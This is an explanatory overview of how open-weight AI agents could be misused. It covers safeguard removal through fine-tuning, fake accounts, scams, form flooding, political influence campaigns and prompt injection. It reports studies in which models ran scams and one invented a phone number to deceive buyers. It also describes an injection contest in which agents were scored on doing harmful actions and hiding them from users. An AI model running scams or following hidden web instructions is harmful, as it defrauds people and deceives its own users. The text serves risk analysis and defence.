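Running an open-weight agent at home gives scammers the same privacy as other users. People used software for spam and fraud before computer-use agents existed, but a capable agent could make some of these abuses cheaper and open others to people who can't program. Attackers could also target the agent itself by hiding instructions in a web page it reads.

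### Do open weights make abuse easier?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have needed fewer than 100 training examples to undo protections against such tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals unintentionally, so a company that adapts an agent to its own forms may end up with a less cautious one.

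Companies that host models act on misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence operation that the company disrupted. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor its use in this way or recall copies that people have downloaded. Any fix reaches only people who install the new version, which an abuser has no reason to do.

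The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards, but one skilled person can publish a modified copy of the model for everyone else. Leaving harmful subjects out of the training data seems to resist tampering better. That may help keep a model from learning about weapons, but it does little against fake reviews, because an agent can post them just by writing a paragraph and filling in a form, which honest users also want it to do.

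Defenders of open models reply that closed ones have some of the same weaknesses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers also removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service. Restricting downloads of open models would not prevent this, but OpenAI can at least see who uses the service and close their accounts.

Open models also have uses that restrictions would hinder. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes agents that pose as victims until a scammer reveals the bank account meant to receive the money. A hosted model might refuse to do this. For *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), researchers ran a model on their own research cluster to analyse recorded conversations, so no transcript left the cluster.

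In 2024 a US government agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The best agent in April 2024 completed only 12% of OSWorld's tasks, so that conclusion is weak evidence about today's agents. Newer evidence is also limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that few evaluations test what an open model can do after someone has deliberately retrained it to cause harm.

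Open weights probably matter most for abuse that takes thousands of sessions, because a company hosting the model would have a good chance of noticing it. The company would be unlikely to notice a single fake review.

### Fake accounts and reviews

Fake accounts were already cheap before agents could open them. Websites often text new users a code to check that they have a phone number, and dealers with large stocks of SIM cards sell access to these codes. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* puts the average price of a code over the year to July 2025 at $0.26 in the US and $0.10 in the UK. In August 2026, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* described about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, most of them dormant, probably to be used once they were older and looked more trustworthy.

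Agents have since opened fake social network accounts themselves, in the political campaigns described below. That they will also post fake reviews in bulk is still mainly a prediction. Language models can already write the reviews, and an agent could also log in, find the product and post them. On sites that accept reviews only from buyers, it would also have to make a purchase.

Simple programs are still good enough for some attacks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports that one marketplace received 414,210 visits from programs that posed as an AI agent while trying stolen passwords. The programs only had to look like an agent, which could help them get into a site that admits agents.

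### Scams

Scams have traditionally needed many people to talk to victims. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether models would do this work. Ten models played a seller who offers free garden furniture and asks for a delivery fee of up to $70 in advance. The instructions never used the word "scam" and included no tricks to get around safeguards. In 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), the simulated buyer paid.

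The six open-weight models got paid in 76% of their conversations, compared with 40% for the four closed ones. Among the closed models, Grok 4.7 refused every time, Claude Opus 5.5 got paid in 21% of its conversations, and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro in 75%. A closed model therefore won't necessarily refuse, particularly when the request looks like ordinary selling.

Each model played both the scammer and the buyer, and the buyer was instructed to want the furniture and pay for delivery. So the 61% is a much better measure of the models' willingness to run the scam than of how many people would fall for it. Squire works for F-Secure, which sells protection against online fraud.

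A December 2026 preprint by Francis, Bright and Gallacher tested whether agents could also handle the websites. EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026) summarises the results. Nineteen models each made ten attempts at a romance scam, using simulated dating, social networking and email services. In 21 of the 190 runs (11%), the agent emailed a request for a bank transfer with payment details. All 21 runs used open-weight models. The simulated targets always cooperated, so this test also doesn't show how real people would respond.

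Meta reports that real scammers use AI to mass-produce profiles, make images and translate their messages. The idea that agents will run whole scams on real people in large numbers is a prediction.

### Tickets, stock and public forms

Ticket brokers were using software to buy up seats before Ticketmaster's 2007 court victory, and in 2016 the US outlawed using software to get around ticket sellers' limits. A computer-use agent may be worse at buying tickets for a popular concert than an ordinary bot, because it can take a minute or more to get through a few screens, and the seats may be gone by then.

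Agents would be more useful on sites where nobody has found it worthwhile to write a bot, such as those that take bookings for campsites, restaurant tables or driving tests. A tout could give the same one-sentence instruction for 500 small sites and resell the bookings. This prediction depends on agents getting better at using live websites. In the ClawBench tests, the best of eight agents from early 2026 completed only a third of the tasks on such sites.

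Public bodies have also been flooded with forms before. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the US telecoms regulator in 2017 about its internet rules were fake. Ordinary software was enough because the form was simple. An agent could word each comment differently and handle longer forms, such as planning objections, requests for records or appeals against fines.

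The main damage would be the time officials spent reading the forms. Submitting 10,000 objections would cost $1,100 at 11 cents each, the price of an OSWorld task with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If an official spent five minutes on each, reading them would take 833 hours. A council couldn't reject every objection an agent submitted, because some residents would use agents to make genuine complaints.

### Political posting

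Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in Science in 2026) that AI "swarms" could make a fringe opinion look popular. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. They say swarms could harm democracy, depending on how platforms and governments respond. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) adds that a large volume of AI-written political content isn't necessarily a swarm.

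Some of this has already happened. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built agents on downloadable Chinese models. According to a reprint, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the agents handled every stage of social media campaigns, from opening fake accounts to coordinating their messages. US officials called the campaigns crude and said the operators had turned off the models' safeguards in most cases.

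The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and attracted nearly 80,000 followers. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) describes what may be the same network, with four Facebook accounts, 31 Instagram accounts and about 79,400 followers. If so, a few people could have run the accounts by hand, and the size of the audience is weak evidence that agents made the campaign more effective.

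One of the Israeli campaigns used many more accounts. IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, gave agents control of accounts that posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, its co-founder said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, that only about 1,000 worked and that the agents had little success. He called the project defensive research. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) reports that Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts.

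None of these cases shows that agents changed many people's opinions, and earlier campaigns run by people may not have done so either. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Agents could make such a campaign cheaper and quicker to adjust, but they would still have to reach people who don't already agree.

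### How good does an abuser's agent need to be?

Suppose an attempt at abuse costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and is worth $v$ when it succeeds. The average gain per attempt is

$$pv - c$$

so an attempt is worth making only if $v$ is greater than $c/p$.

| Cost per attempt | Success rate | Smallest worthwhile prize |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 40% | $2.50 |
| $1.00 | 85% | $1.18 |
| $0.10 | 40% | $0.25 |
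| $0.10 | 85% | $0.12 |

Raising an agent's success rate from 40% to 85% roughly doubles the average income from each attempt. When the cost of an attempt falls tenfold, abuse becomes worthwhile for a payoff only a tenth as large. If a fake review is worth 50 cents to a seller, attempts that cost $1 each lose money even at an 85% success rate, while attempts that cost 10 cents make money even at 40%.

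An honest user usually has more to lose from a failure. If each failure costs an extra $L$, the agent is worth using only when

$$p > \frac{L+c}{L+v}$$

If a task is worth $2, each attempt costs 11 cents, and a failure costs an honest user $50 (because a bill goes unpaid, for example), the agent has to succeed more than 96% of the time to be worth using. An abuser who loses nothing more when an attempt fails breaks even at a success rate of 5.5%, or 16% if each failure also costs them a 26-cent account. So an agent could be useful for abuse well before most people would trust it with their bills.

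The romance scam test partly supports this. Almost nine in ten of the 190 runs failed, but at about 30 cents a run, each of the 21 completed requests cost about $2.70. However, some of the smaller models could not complete the sequence at all. A long scam needs every step to work, so an agent that does well on short tasks may still be too weak for it. The abuser's advantage is clearer for short jobs such as posting a comment.

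Evidence from real platforms fits less well with the idea that the cost of using a model is the main obstacle to abuse. If it were, cheap agents should already have caused a large rise in abuse. In August 2026 Meta wrote that it had "not yet seen these capabilities deployed extensively at scale" by abusers. Meta has an interest in presenting its defences as effective, and it can't count the agents it fails to recognise. Abusers may also need time to adopt new tools. Still, its report is some evidence that much of the cost of abuse comes from other things, such as getting accounts and keeping them open.

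### Pages that give instructions to a visiting agent

An agent's user can also be the victim, through prompt injection. For example, a user might ask an agent to compare kettles, and a product review might contain hidden instructions to send the user's address to a stranger. The model receives both the request and the hidden instructions as text, and may follow the hidden instructions. Each extra visit costs the attacker almost nothing, so the attack can be profitable even with a low success rate.

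*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final message. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When agents operated a screen, the average success rate was 3.1%; it was 1.1% for Opus 4.5 and 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

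The researchers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model:

| Model | Weights | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

Kimi faced only 2,449 of the attacks because it couldn't read images. The collection also contains more attacks that had worked on weak models, which makes those models look worse. Open models were generally more vulnerable, but closed models varied widely, which suggests that training matters more than whether people can download the weights.

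These rates don't show how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess. But an attacker who finds a text that works can show it to every agent that visits the page. Anyone can also practise on an open-weight model at home, where nobody will notice the failed attempts.

Newer closed models did better in a June 2026 test. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried 140 multi-step attacks on browser agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none succeeded. With that many attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.6%. Earlier papers reported rates of 42% to 98%. Saban attributes the difference mainly to the earlier papers using attack texts optimised by software, and notes that many of the models they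 tested are now retired. Saban's own attacks were handwritten, so a determined attacker might do better. The same models were also less resistant in programming, where some handwritten attacks succeeded every time.

*ScamWorld* (2026) provides more recent results for open models. It sent agents to fraudulent websites that deceive them about a purchase, which is a different danger from pages that contain instructions for the agent. When a site asked for payment to a personal account outside the normal checkout, it deceived GPT-5.6 Luna 10% of the time and Claude Haiku 5.5 12% of the time. It deceived two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 25% and 39% of the time. All four did worse when a shop offered goods it couldn't supply, with rates from 24% to 47%.

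Choosing a resistant model helps, and letting it reason before it acts may help too. The share of saved attacks that worked on Kimi K2 was 35% with reasoning switched off and 30% with it on. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend defences outside the model, such as limiting what the agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. For example, a home user could keep the agent in a browser that isn't logged in to a bank, and approve every payment personally. Reading the agent's final report isn't enough, because a successful attack may have changed it.

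### What still gets in an abuser's way?

A capable agent doesn't come with a phone number. In Squire's test, running a conversation cost at most 1.5 cents, including the simulated buyer. The seller took at least $35 from a buyer who paid, so on model costs alone, the scam would break even if one conversation in about 2,300 succeeded. Adding the price of a phone verification changes this considerably:

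| Where the account is registered | Average price of a verification | Conversations per $35 payment at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| UK | $0.10 | 304 |
| US | $0.26 | 127 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 11 |
| Japan | $4.93 | 7 |

These figures assume a new account for every conversation. If a US account lasts for ten conversations, the scam breaks even when one conversation in about 850 leads to a payment. A platform that removes fraudulent accounts sooner therefore makes the scam more expensive, even if it never recognises the agent.

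The University of Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. These rules are less effective on sites where an account from one country can reach people in another. For instance, a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about a US election, whereas WhatsApp shows which country a number comes from.

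Network addresses add to the cost. Some platforms ban an address after a failed registration, so sellers of fake accounts route traffic through mobile networks. A paid verification also doesn't always produce an account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%.

Asking sellers to identify themselves helps only if someone verifies the answer. The most cautious buyers in Squire's test wanted a name, a phone number or an established profile, and they paid in 21% of the conversations in which the seller continued the pitch. But some models invented these details. Kimi K3 gave a made-up phone number in 16 of these conversations and got paid in all 16. A marketplace could have prevented this by checking the seller's identity itself.

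Payment can be a stronger barrier. A buyer who pays on delivery loses nothing if the furniture never arrives, and a deposit makes it expensive to hold 500 restaurant tables. A scammer also needs somewhere to receive the money, often an account borrowed from someone who doesn't know what it will be used for. Banks can freeze that account whether an agent or a person wrote the messages.

Human reviewers can investigate a suspicious seller or phone someone who has supposedly filed an objection, but they cost far more per case than an agent does, so they can't examine everything. Software can help by looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. Meta says this often reveals scam networks whose individual posts look ordinary. Abusers can make their agents behave less alike, but doing so takes time and money.

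The law can reach the people behind an agent even when no company controls it. In October 2026, Meta and 14 other technology companies joined police from ten countries in an operation against West African scam networks, according to Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026). Another joint operation with the US Justice Department and the Thai police contributed to 63 arrests. Scammers often relocate after such operations. After pressure on scam compounds in Southeast Asia, Meta saw signs that the scammers were setting up in other countries. A group that runs downloaded models could relocate more easily because it would have fewer workers to move.
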